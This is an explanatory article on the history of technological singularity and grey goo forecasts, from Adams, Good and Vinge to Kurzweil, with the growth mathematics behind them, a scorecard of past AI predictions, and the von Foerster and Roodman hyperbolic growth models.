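# Forecasts of the technological singularity and warnings of grey goo: the dates, the reception and the track record

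## What is a technological singularity, and what does a forecast of one predict?

A technological singularity is a supposed point at which technological change becomes so fast, or so alien, that nobody can predict human affairs beyond it. Most people who expect one think artificial intelligence (AI) will cause it, as machines become cleverer than people, take over inventing, and invent faster than people can follow. For more than a century, writers have predicted the years in which this point, or milestones on the way to it, would arrive, and some of those years have passed. A related fear is that machines will copy themselves without limit. Its best-known form is grey goo, a hypothetical mass of self-replicating nanomachines (machines on the scale of molecules) that consumes the living world for raw material.

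### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The word "singularity" came into the discussion through Stanislaw Ulam's obituary of his friend, the mathematician John von Neumann, who died in February 1957. In *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. The remark is a one-sentence paraphrase that gives no year and does not mention machines smarter than people. Later writers have read more into it. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for the think tank Sapience Project, describes von Neumann as forecasting the singularity's arrival, which goes beyond anything Ulam reported. One page after the remark, Ulam wrote that von Neumann's guesses about the approach and course of the Second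 World War were mostly right, but that his fear of another calamity almost straight after it proved wrong.

The statistician I. J. Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, supplied a mechanism. (Many later works date the paper to 1965.) He opened by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and defined it as a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this process, with each generation of machines faster than the last, an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention people need to make, provided that it is docile enough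 to tell them how to control it. The AI researcher Toby Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, quotes the passage but omits the proviso.

Good's definition does not specify how much better each new machine is, so it does not by itself imply the explosion that he thought would "unquestionably" follow. In Walsh's counterexample, each generation gains half as much as the one before it, so the machines can improve forever without exceeding twice their starting level (1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2). An explosion therefore requires gains to be sustained from one generation to the next, and whether they would be is an empirical question.

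Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes feedback loops that run through improvements in software, in chip technology and in chip production. The software loop has the shortest delays, because the only wait is for new models to be trained, and the chip production loop has the longest, because factories have to be built. Two people who both expect an intelligence explosion may therefore expect quite different speeds.

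Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction writer, gave the idea its present name. He first used "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982, according to his own account in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity*, and then in print in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. There he compared the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence to the centre of a black hole, a transition that nobody on this side can see through. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) listed four ways it might happen: computers that "wake up", large networks that do the same, links between people and computers so close that the users count as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human brain. Vinge read von Neumann as still thinking of normal progress, whereas he considered superhuman intellect essential to the singularity. Without it, he argued, people would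 get only a glut of technical riches that they never properly absorb.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the idea to a mass readership in 2005 with *The Singularity Is Near*. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes his singularity as a fusion of human and artificial intelligence, the latest stage of an exponential growth in order that Kurzweil traces back to the Big Bang. Tiny robots would make this possible by entering the brain through the capillaries, according to *„Profetul” singularității*, a Romanian news report by Mediafax on his later book. *The Singularity has been postponed* (2026), in which the economist John Quiggin reprints his sceptical 2005 review, summarises the claim as an almost instantaneous change in what it means to be human.

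Eden reasonably complains that one word now covers both a machine superintelligence that may threaten human existence and a merger with machines that would free people from disease and ageing. A forecast of "the singularity" can therefore be a warning or a promise, and readers cannot tell which from the year alone.

### Three claims under one name

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) sorted the talk about singularities into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a strong one.

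- **Accelerating change.** Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. In the strong form, change follows smooth and usually exponential curves, and a forecaster can read off with fair precision when AI will arrive. Yudkowsky puts Kurzweil here. The idea is older than computers: Fisher and Severini trace it to the historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 built a "Law of Acceleration" on the rate at which coal extraction doubled.
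- **The event horizon.** Human brains have produced all progress so far, and a future shaped by better minds will differ in kind. Strongly put, predicting what a superhuman mind will do takes a mind at least as good, so the time after its arrival is absolutely unpredictable. This is Vinge's school.
- **The intelligence explosion.** Minds that improve minds close a feedback loop. The strong claim likens the loop to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each improvement sets off on average more than one further improvement of similar size, until superintelligence arrives. Good belongs here, and so does Yudkowsky himself.

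The core claims support one another, but the strong claims conflict. Yudkowsky gives the example of extending Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict something about 2099. That contradicts both the event horizon, under which such predictions are impossible, and the intelligence explosion, in which progress would by then run at machine speed and far exceed the old curve.

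Eden treats much the same material as parts of a single idea. He says every careful version of a singularity by the middle of this century combines acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. This describes Vinge's view well but not von Neumann's remark, which doesn't mention superintelligence. Eden himself also reports that the physicist Eric Chaisson accepts acceleration and superintelligence but denies that the step would matter more than earlier ones in cosmic history. Yudkowsky's division is more useful for judging forecasts because the three schools lead to different predictions. Extending a trend curve gives a year. The event horizon school allows a forecast of when the singularity will arrive, but not of what follows. The intelligence explosion school implies that once intelligence can improve itself, the remaining milestones will come in quick succession.

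### Why exponential growth contains no singularity

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops being well behaved, for instance because its value becomes infinite. Walsh points out that exponential growth has no such point. The function 2^t, which doubles with every unit of time, reaches 1,024 at t = 10 and about 10^30 at t = 100, but its value and slope remain finite. No moment on the curve stands out either, because someone who starts measuring later sees the same shape multiplied by a constant. A forecaster who takes a date from an exponential trend therefore also has to choose a threshold, such as the computing power of a human brain.

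Hyperbolic growth behaves differently. Its doubling time keeps shrinking, so that the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. Walsh's example is 1/(1 − t):

| t | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.875 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2^t | 1 | 1.41 | 1.68 | 1.83 | 2 |
| 1/(1 − t) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | infinite |

The doublings in the bottom row take ½, then ¼, then ⅛ of a unit, and infinitely many of them fit in before t = 1. A quantity x grows exponentially if its growth rate is proportional to itself (dx/dt = x), but it follows the hyperbola if a larger x also raises the percentage rate of growth (dx/dt = x²). Even with the much weaker feedback of dx/dt = x^1.1, x starts from 1 and reaches infinity at t = 10. This helps explain why *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) found that even small increasing returns tend to produce radical growth in the models it reviewed.

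No real quantity becomes infinite, so a formula that gives an infinite value at a certain date must fail before that date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* identifies the generation time, the time one trip round the feedback loop takes, as the limiting factor. Growth can reach infinity at a finite date only if that time shrinks rapidly towards zero. If every new generation of machines needs at least a week, a year holds at most 52 generations and a finite amount of progress, however large. The paper also describes growth that outruns every exponential but stays finite at every date, such as 2 raised to the power 2^t. An intelligence explosion could therefore be real, and frightening, without a singularity in the mathematical sense.

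Walsh's second objection concerns the measuring scale. There is no agreed unit of intelligence, and exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. This seems a fair criticism of anyone who infers a dramatic break from an exponential curve alone. It is weaker against forecasts of hyperbolic growth, because the logarithm of a hyperbola also goes to infinity at the same date.

The word may never have been meant so literally. Eden derives it from black holes, which fits Vinge's image. Von Neumann, a mathematician, may have been thinking of "essential singularity", a standard term in the theory of complex functions, but a single paraphrased sentence is not enough to tell which sense he meant.

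### Grey goo and the assembler

A molecular assembler is a hypothetical machine that builds objects by placing molecules one by one. An assembler versatile enough to build almost anything could also build another assembler, and thirty doublings would turn one into more than a billion. Grey goo is the scenario in which such machines escape control and use living matter as their building material. Mediafax lists it as the most extreme of the scenarios associated with Kurzweil's brain robots. The engineer Eric Drexler developed the idea of the assembler in the 1980s, and in 2000 an essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy brought the fear to a wide public. In *Singularity Hypotheses*, Eden, Steinhart and colleagues (2012) begin their overview of the singularity with Joy's warning and include nanotechnology among the technologies that might cause one.

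Fears of grey goo and of a singularity both rest on a process that feeds on its own output. Assemblers build more assemblers, and intelligent machines design more intelligent ones. Neither process requires the other. A copy of an assembler is no better than its parent, so the doubling time stays the same at best, and growth is exponential until matter or energy runs short. In an intelligence explosion, by contrast, each generation improves on the last, so the doubling time itself may fall.

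### What gets a date, and in what form

Forecasters date at least four different things under the general heading of transformative AI.

| Milestone | What must have happened | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | AI can take over the coding work of an AI company; the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses this milestone | People may still decide what to research |
| Artificial general intelligence (AGI) | AI matches people across most cognitive tasks | Which tasks, and which people |
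| Superintelligence | AI is far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks | How far is "far" |
| Singularity | Change is too fast or too alien for anyone to predict human affairs beyond it | Which of the three schools applies |

Even scholars define the terms loosely. Fisher and Severini say they have no very precise idea of AGI in mind, only AI that equals or exceeds human intelligence across a range of tasks. A person can also expect one milestone without expecting the next. In 2016, for example, Walsh thought that superhuman AI was 30 or 40 years away and that a runaway singularity was improbable.

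Mediafax reports that Kurzweil still expects computers to reach human-level intelligence in 2029 and the singularity to occur in 2045. Two people who accept both forecasts could seem to disagree by sixteen years if one cited the first date and the other cited the second. The gap between the dates is also a forecast that can be disputed, because a believer in the strong intelligence explosion would expect far less than sixteen years between the milestones.

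Forecasters also give dates in several forms. A point date, such as Kurzweil's 2045, is a single year with no indication of how sure the forecaster is. A range shows some doubt. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030, though "surprised" could mean a chance of one in five or one in fifty. A median date is the year by which a forecaster gives the event a 50% chance of having happened. In a passage that Vinge quotes, Good called it "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine would exist within the twentieth century, which puts his median no later than 2000.

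A forecaster's median date is the year by which she thinks the event is 50% likely to have happened, and it is easily mistaken for the year in which she expects it. For example, a hypothetical forecaster gives AGI a 15% chance of arriving by the end of 2030, 35% by 2035, 50% by 2040, 70% by 2050 and 90% by 2100, with a 10% chance that it never arrives. Her median is 2040, but the same forecast makes 2031 to 2035 the most likely five-year period, at 20%. If an interviewer asks her when AGI will arrive assuming that it does, her median moves to about 2038. A colleague who thinks it 60% likely that AGI never arrives has no median date, but he will still give a year if a survey asks him to assume that it does.

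## Which dates have been given, and what became of them?

The dates in the well-known forecasts from before 1980 have all passed without the predicted events, while the main dates given by Vinge and Kurzweil have not yet passed. Scoring the forecasts requires checking what each forecaster wrote, because later accounts often change the year, the event or both.

### Henry Adams and the law of squares

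The historian Henry Adams gave three different years. In *A Law of Acceleration*, the 1904 chapter of his autobiography, he measured progress by the world's coal output, which by his rough estimate doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900. He checked this rate against the power of steamships. A passenger in 1905 could hire the use of 30,000 horsepower to cross the ocean, and halving that figure for every ten years before then gave 234 horsepower for 1835, which he considered accurate enough. At this rate, he wrote, every American who lived into the year 2000 "would know how to control unlimited power". Power was still limited in 2000, and Americans paid for electricity by the kilowatt-hour.

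Five years later, in an essay printed in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*, Adams replaced coal with what he called the law of squares. He divided history into phases of thought, each lasting the square root of the previous phase's length in years. The mechanical phase ran for 300 years, from 1600 to 1900, so the religious phase before it must have lasted 300², or 90,000 years. The electric phase would last √300 years, which he rounded to seventeen and a half, and end in 1917. An "ethereal" phase of about four years (√17.5) would follow, bringing thought "to the limit of its possibilities in the year 1921". If the mechanical phase lasted another century, the electric and ethereal phases would last about 20 and 4½ years, the second ending in about 2025.

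Fisher and Severini report that Adams expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by or before 2025, but this combines two separate calculations. The phrase appears three pages before the date, in a passage where Adams gives successive phases the values 6, 36 and 1,296. The twentieth century then gets 1,296², about 1.7 million, so its curve looks vertical on any chart that also shows the earlier values. The straight line therefore describes the twentieth century and is based on the law of squares, not on coal. Adams's main date was 1921, and 2025 was his fallback.

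The arithmetic does not support either year, because the square root of a length of time depends on the unit. If Adams had counted in months instead of years, the mechanical phase would have lasted 3,600 months, the electric phase 60 months (five years) and the ethereal phase less than eight months. Thought would then have reached its limit in 1905, before he wrote the essay.

It is hard to tell how seriously Adams meant his forecast. He commented on 1921, "It may well be!", but allowed that thought might instead settle into an indefinitely long stationary period. Burich (1987) blames Adams's love of paradox for part of the confusion about his mixture of science and history.

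### The first AI researchers

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing predicted something much more definite, and far smaller, than a singularity. He said that in about fifty years a computer would imitate a person in typed conversation so well that an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes. No program could do this in 2000. Chatbots built on large language models did it in the 2020s, about two decades later than Turing predicted.

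Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, was bolder. In a 1957 talk he predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and computers would write music that critics found beautiful. The chess forecast came true thirty years late, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. His most quoted prediction is that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers often date it to 1965, but Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down the original texts of many early forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder of research, dates it to 1960, which makes the deadline 1980.

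Muehlhauser doubts that Simon had human-level AI in mind, because the same passage leaves people plenty of work. Simon expected them to keep a comparative advantage in driving earth-moving equipment, in some kinds of problem solving and in services that need face-to-face contact. This qualifies the economic forecast more than the technical one, because comparative advantage can keep people employed even at tasks a machine could do, as long as the machine is relatively more productive elsewhere. On either reading, machines in 1980 could not do all the work that a person could do.

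I. J. Good, who described the intelligence explosion, published at least four estimates, according to Muehlhauser's collection of quotations. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which gives 1972 to 1989. This assumed that people would build one within a hundred years, which he thought more likely than not. In 1962 he gave 1978 as the date for the whole process, from a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, through a baby Newton, to an explosive development in science. He estimated the cost at 10^(8.7 ± 1.0) dollars, or between about $50 million and $5 billion. He then claimed that an ultraintelligent machine was more probable than not within the twentieth century. By 1970 he expected one in about 1994, give or take ten years. His central date was therefore sixteen years away in 1962 and twenty-four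 years away in 1970.

Muehlhauser cites a later account that John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", started Stanford's AI project in 1963 aiming to build a fully intelligent machine in a decade. Markoff (2016) likewise reports in *When Is the Singularity?*, a *New York Times* article, that McCarthy told his Pentagon funders it would take ten years. Both accounts are second-hand. Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, said in 1961 that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within his lifetime (he died in 2016), and wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

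Some of the most extravagant dates reached the public through journalists. According to Markoff, the *New York Times* reported in 1958 that the US Navy would have a "thinking machine" in about a year for about $100,000. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as promising a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it and circulated a rebuttal. The article is unreliable in any case, since its author, Brad Darrach, called Turing "Ronald" and claimed that Shakey, a Stanford robot that could barely get down a straight corridor, could explore the Moon for months without instructions from Earth. Minsky later recalled that he had shared McCarthy's view that an intelligent system was anywhere from four to four hundred years away. But Muehlhauser found no record of McCarthy expressing this view before 1977, so what Minsky expected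 in 1970 remains unknown.

### The colleagues who gave no dates

Muehlhauser found that most early publications on AI contain no estimate of how fast the field would advance. Simon, Good and Minsky were outspoken exceptions. A later collection of 65 published forecasts includes only five made before 1971 by the first AI scientists. Researchers who expected slow progress may have had less reason to write about it.

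A 1961 panel discussion shows the disagreement. John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs and said he had no expertise in computers, had lectured on what AI programs could not do. McCarthy told him that his general picture was "almost completely false" because it rested on the computers of the day, and Pierce replied that he was not at all converted. When Minsky offered to bet that an existing IBM computer, properly programmed, would eventually read handwriting faster than a person, Pierce asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live to see it.

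Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had attended the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where the field of artificial intelligence began, but he took a position close to Pierce's. At the same panel he argued that recognising patterns and translating languages might require a new type of computer, in which no single component has a simple, describable function and only groups of components do anything useful. This description fits present-day neural networks fairly well. He thought such a machine might be very difficult for people to invent. In 1963 he wrote that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came.

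In 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking by themselves before 1980. He reckoned that left about fifteen years in which people and computers would think best as partners, but added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500".

In the earliest known survey of experts, in 1972, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence estimated when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level. Of these, 27% chose twenty years or less, 32% chose twenty to fifty years, and 42% chose more than fifty. The median estimate therefore fell between 1992 and 2022, well after the dates Simon and Good gave. The survey did not ask how confident the respondents were. Short forecasts were a minority view, but they were not limited to a few famous men, since more than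 a quarter of the respondents expected human-level intelligence by 1992.

By the mid-1970s the founders had become more cautious. McCarthy said in 1977 that the field needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first. He said it would take five to 500 years, a range so wide that the forecast is almost impossible to get wrong.

### Solomonoff and Moravec

Money and publicity returned to AI in the early 1980s with expert systems, programs that apply a large stock of facts and rules in one narrow field. Few of the people involved promised human-level machines. The collection Muehlhauser examined contains only three individual forecasts of human-level AI made from 1971 to 1992. Two were by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one was by the AI scientist David Waltz, and all three were extrapolated from computing power.

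In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of the mathematical theory of inductive inference, set out a series of milestones. The bottleneck was a general theory of problem solving, which he thought might take one to 50 years, and much more probably two to 25. Machines that usefully improve themselves and machines that can read almost any English text would follow in perhaps five to ten years. A machine with roughly human problem-solving ability in selected fields, such as mathematics and science, would follow a few years later. The likelier intervals add up to a date between the mid-1990s and the early 2020s for this last machine.

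Solomonoff made a separate calculation, based on costs, for the last step, to machines with many times the capacity of all computer scientists together. He put the hardware for one human brain at $10 million in 1985 and the computer science community at ten thousand brains, for a total of $100 billion. With costs halving about every four years, the same hardware would cost $100 million in 2025. If someone then spent $10 million a year on it, and the artificial scientists sped up the improvement of computers in proportion to their numbers, his equations went to infinity about eleven years later, in 2036.

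Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down near that point, not as a real prediction, but he did expect at least hundredfold growth in those eleven years. In an afterthought, he conceded that he might have set the cost of a brain too low by a factor of three to ten. At his own rate of improvement, that alone would delay the result by six to thirteen years. But he also thought he had overestimated the size of machine needed to match the community by at least as much, since the parts of one large machine can cooperate far better than separate people. The date is still open. The transcriber of an online edition, not Solomonoff, gives a range of 2022 to 2076 for this last milestone by adding up the shortest and longest intervals.

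Moravec's estimate covered only hardware. At a 1992 workshop on building a thinking machine, as Vinge reports, most participants agreed with him that computers would match the raw power of the human brain in ten to forty years (between about 2002 and 2032). Nobody can say whether that has happened without knowing how much computing a brain does, and the participants disagreed widely about this. One minority thought the largest computers of 1992 were within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Another suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people assume, in which case the shortfall could be a factor of ten billion. Equal intelligence would also need software, which Vinge expected to be tricky and to arrive only after the hardware was substantially more powerful than a brain.

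### Vinge's thirty years and Kurzweil's fixed dates

Vinge's forecast is easy to score wrongly because his 1993 paper dates the creation of greater-than-human intelligence in two ways. He first wrote that he believed it would occur "during the next thirty years", a period that ended in 2023 without it. He then mentioned a remark by the writer Charles Platt that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, and gave a range of 2005 to 2030 so as not to hide behind a relative date. The thirty-year forecast was wrong, but the range, which he offered as the more specific version, stays open until the end of 2030.

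In *The Technological Singularity*, the notes for a talk at an AI conference, Vinge (2010) told friends who asked whether the world was on schedule that he still expected the singularity in the same period. He called it the most likely "non-catastrophic outcome", so a global disaster before 2030 would not refute the forecast. He was more guarded in a 1995 interview with *Wired*, which Elon University keeps in its database of predictions. There he gave no year and made everything depend on whether people "ever succeed" in building machines as smart as themselves.

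More unusually, Vinge said in 1993 that if no singularity was coming, he would expect improvements in computer hardware to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers would be unable to automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips. In 2010 he judged that hardware was still keeping to Moravec's projections. In 2016 Markoff reported that Moore's Law seemed close to stalling, which he took as evidence against any quick path to thinking machines. If this was the sign Vinge had described, it came more than a decade later than his description implied.

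Kurzweil, the best-known forecaster of AI, has not postponed his dates, although people often complain that AI forecasters always do. He has given 2045 for the singularity since *The Singularity Is Near* in 2005, and Mediafax reports that he kept the year in his 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*. The sequel also keeps 2029 for computers that reach human-level intelligence, a year that goes back to his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Good's central date, by contrast, moved sixteen years within eight years.

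Others have blurred Kurzweil's two milestones. Markoff, for example, gives 2045 as Kurzweil's year for machines to surpass human capabilities. Kurzweil expects much more by then. In a *Guardian* interview quoted by Mediafax, he spoke of multiplying intelligence a millionfold.

Neither of Kurzweil's dates has arrived yet, and keeping them for decades does not make them accurate. Markoff wrote in 2016 that a vast majority of AI researchers were sceptical of the singularity. A decade later, Kurzweil's date of 2029 looks early but no longer eccentric. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found that the central estimates for AGI from prediction markets and models based on computing power fall in the 2030s.

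### The dates side by side

In the table, a forecast that gives a range of years stays open until the last year ends, and one that came true late still counts as unfulfilled at its date. The table omits the forecast of three to eight years attributed to Minsky because he denied the quotation.

| Who | Year of forecast | Event predicted | Date given | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | 1904 | Americans know how to control unlimited power | 2000 | Passed unfulfilled |
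| Adams | 1909 | Thought reaches the limit of its possibilities | 1921, or about 2025 | Both years passed; event too vague to judge |
| Turing | 1950 | A computer often passes for a person in a five-minute conversation | About 2000 | Passed unfulfilled; achieved in the 2020s |
| Simon | 1957 | A computer is world chess champion | 1967 | Passed unfulfilled; achieved in 1997 |
| Good | 1959 | A really useful artificial brain | 1972 to 1989 | Passed unfulfilled |
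| Simon | 1960 | Machines can do any work that a man can do | 1980 | Passed unfulfilled |
| Good | 1962 | Machines cause an explosive development in science | 1978 | Passed unfulfilled |
| McCarthy (as others reported) | About 1963 | A fully intelligent machine | About 1973 | Passed unfulfilled |
| Good | 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, more probable than not | By 2000 | Passed unfulfilled |
| Minsky | 1967 | The problem of creating AI is "substantially solved" | Within a generation | Passed unfulfilled, if a generation is about 30 years |
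| Good | 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | 1984 to 2004 | Passed unfulfilled |
| Solomonoff | 1985 | Machines far exceed the whole computer science community | By about 2036 | Still open |
| Moravec (as Vinge reported) | By 1992 | Computer hardware matches the human brain | About 2002 to 2032 | Too vague to judge |
| Vinge | 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | Within thirty years (2023) | Passed unfulfilled |
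| Vinge | 1993, kept in 2010 | The same | 2005 to 2030 | Still open |
| Kurzweil | 1999, kept in 2024 | Human-level AI | 2029 | Still open |
| Kurzweil | 2005, kept in 2024 | The singularity | 2045 | Still open |

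## How do forecasters calculate a date?

Forecasters usually calculate a date by extending a curve. They choose something measurable, such as the number of people alive or the speed of computers, fit a growth rule to past figures, and work out when the curve will reach a chosen endpoint. The growth rule and the endpoint affect the date at least as much as the data do. Three curves have been especially influential: a hyperbola through world population or economic output, an exponential through computing power, and, recently, an exponential through the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. Other forecasters survey experts, or estimate the odds from how long AI researchers have tried without success.

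### The doomsday equation of 1960

In *Doomsday* (1960), von Foerster, Mora and Amiot calculated that the world's population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. They knew that no population can be infinite and wanted to provoke an argument about birth control.

Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population down, because its members compete for food. Von Foerster and his colleagues thought that people might be an exception, since people can talk to one another. A population that communicates can act like a single player in a game against nature, and a larger population may play it better. They therefore let the growth rate rise with the number of people N, in proportion to N^(1/k). The solution is a hyperbola:

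N = K / (t₀ − t)^k

Here t is the year, t₀ is the year in which N becomes infinite, and K and k are constants. The team fitted t₀, K and k by least squares to 24 estimates of world population, covering the time of Christ to the 1950s. They obtained t₀ = 2026.87, K = 1.79 × 10¹¹ and k = 0.990. The curve typically differed from the estimates by about 7%. Because k is close to 1, the percentage growth rate is nearly proportional to the population, so doubling the population roughly doubles the rate.

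For the start of 1960, the time left is 2026.87 − 1960 = 66.87 years. Raising this to the power 0.990 gives 64.1, and dividing 179 billion by 64.1 gives a population of 2.79 billion. The other rows of the table use the same steps, and the table includes modern estimates of the real population for comparison.

| Start of year | Years left | Population from the formula | Real population |
|---|---|---|---|
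| 1960 | 66.87 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1987 | 39.87 | 4.7 billion | 5.0 billion |
| 1990 | 36.87 | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion |
| 2000 | 26.87 | 6.9 billion | 6.1 billion |
| 2025 | 1.87 | 96 billion | 8.2 billion |

In early October 2026 the predicted Friday, 13 November, is still five weeks away, but the forecast has plainly failed. The exact day was never a serious prediction. The fit gave t₀ an error of 5.5 years either way, and Yakovenko (2025) points out in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. The forecast's subtitle also made it conditional on population growing as it had in the previous two millennia.

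The formula also fails when applied to the distant past. Von Foerster and his colleagues calculated that the population would have been a single person about 200 billion years ago, which is several times longer than any estimate of the age of the universe. They offered this as fun, and explained that the assumption of communication loses its meaning in the remote past. Still, it shows that a curve can closely fit every available figure and yet give absurd results for earlier and later dates.

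### Why population left the curve

The growth rate in a hyperbola has to keep rising. The formula's growth rate is k divided by the years left until the predicted date, which gives 1.5% a year in 1960, 2.7% in 1990 and 53% at the start of 2025. The actual rate peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and has since fallen by half, according to Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), an article for the funder Open Philanthropy.

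Scott Alexander gives the best-known explanation in *1960* (2019), a Slate Star Codex post that he labels very speculative and credits largely to a conversation with the AI researcher Paul Christiano. For most of history, he argues, more people had more ideas, better ideas produced more food, and more food fed more people. In the twentieth century, couples began to have fewer children than they could feed (the demographic transition). Growing wealth then no longer brought matching growth in the number of inventors, which Alexander says cancelled the singularity.

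Alexander says that population left the hyperbolic path in 1961, the year after the paper appeared. This is too early if he means the number of people alive, which the table shows was still above the curve in 1990 and fell below it only in the middle of that decade. Umpleby's list of the published replies, *Papers on World Population*, includes his own 1987 contribution to *Science*, *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*. The growth rate had by then been falling for almost twenty years, so anyone who checked the forecast only against total population would have thought it was doing well long after the process behind it had changed. Alexander's explanation still holds, since falling births account for the drop in the growth rate whenever it began.

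A hyperbola is easier to check if one plots 1/N instead of N, because the curve then becomes a straight line that reaches zero at the singularity. Yakovenko, a physicist, did this with data up to 2023. The line is nearly straight from about 1800 to 2000, and it points to 2030, close to the original answer. After 2000 the figures bend away from it. To describe the bend, Yakovenko replaced the time left with a quantity that never reaches zero:

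N = C / √((2030 − t)² + 32²)

With C at 263 billion, the new formula has the population peaking in 2030 at 263/32, or about 8.2 billion, and then declining. The old formula gave an infinite population in that year.

This peak is a further extrapolation, and probably a poor one. Yakovenko used World Bank figures, which run slightly below those of the United Nations, but the UN already counted about 8.2 billion people in 2025, with the total still rising by roughly 70 million a year. His finding about the past is more secure. When he fitted population from 10,000 BCE to 1700, he got a much slower curve, with its singularity in the year 3130. The hyperbola with a singularity in 2030 began around 1700, and he attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. This conflicts with the claim by von Foerster and his colleagues that Elizabeth I of England could have predicted doomsday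 to within 110 years from the evidence available to her, which suggests that a single law held for two thousand years. A forecaster in 1700 with modern estimates of population up to that date could have put the singularity eleven centuries later than von Foerster did.

### Roodman's model of world output

If ideas drive growth, the size of the economy may be a better measure than population, because a rich society can spend more on research than a poor one. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Roodman (2020) fitted a curve to gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. His series starts in 10,000 BCE with $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars, which is 4 million people times a subsistence income of $400, and ends in 2019 with $73.6 trillion.

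Informally, his equation for output y is:

growth rate of y = s·y^B + δ + random shock

The first term is the return on the part of output that people invest, the second is a constant drift, and the third covers plagues, wars and lucky inventions. The exponent B matters most because it determines whether growth is exponential (B = 0) or hyperbolic (B > 0). Roodman estimated B at 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by nearly half (2^0.55 ≈ 1.46).

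Without the drift and the shocks, output is proportional to 1 / (t₀ − t)^(1/B), and 1/B is about 1.8, so output grows about 3.5-fold each time the number of years left until t₀ halves. If t₀ is 2047, there were 28 years left in 2019, when output was $74 trillion. Output would be about $260 trillion in 2033, with 14 years left, and about $900 trillion in 2040, with seven left. It would pass $30 quadrillion by the start of 2046.

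Unlike the 1960 method, this one includes random shocks. Roodman borrowed his mathematics from finance, where economists use it to price options on shares whose value fluctuates, and used it to calculate how likely output is to have exploded by each year. Starting from 2019, the median year is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. The chance that output never explodes is about 1 in 10⁶⁹, assuming that the equation is right. As Roodman notes, the range also leaves out any doubt about the equation, so it is much too narrow as a forecast for the real world.

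Roodman also reran the calculation on other data, and the year moved a good deal.

| Data | Median year of explosion |
|---|---|
| World output since 10,000 BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 (his preferred version) | 2047 |
| The same, with the uncertain early figures lowered | 2050 |
| The same, with the uncertain early figures raised | 2043 |
| Output since 1 million BCE, yearly figures after 1950 | 2060 |
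| Output since 1 million BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 | 2041 |
| The preferred version, stopping in 2000 | 2031 |
| World population in place of output | 2175 |

Most of the ancient figures are guesses, but errors in them have little effect on the calculated date. Recent figures affect it much more. A forecaster who used the preferred version in 2000 would have put the explosion 31 years away. One who repeated the exercise in 2019 would have put it 28 years away, only three years closer after 19 years.

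Growth has stopped accelerating. Under the basic formula, the growth rate is 1.8 divided by the years left before the singularity, which gives about 6.5% for 2019. The economy doubled between 2000 and 2019, a rate of about 3.7% a year. To find when growth departed from its earlier course, Roodman fitted the model to the data before each point and compared the next figure with thousands of simulated continuations. Output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulations, and the figures for 1870 and 1913 were also unusually high. Every figure since 1990 was unusually low. A curve that looks smooth over twelve thousand years can therefore be wrong for a century at a time, which is longer than the period the forecast covers.

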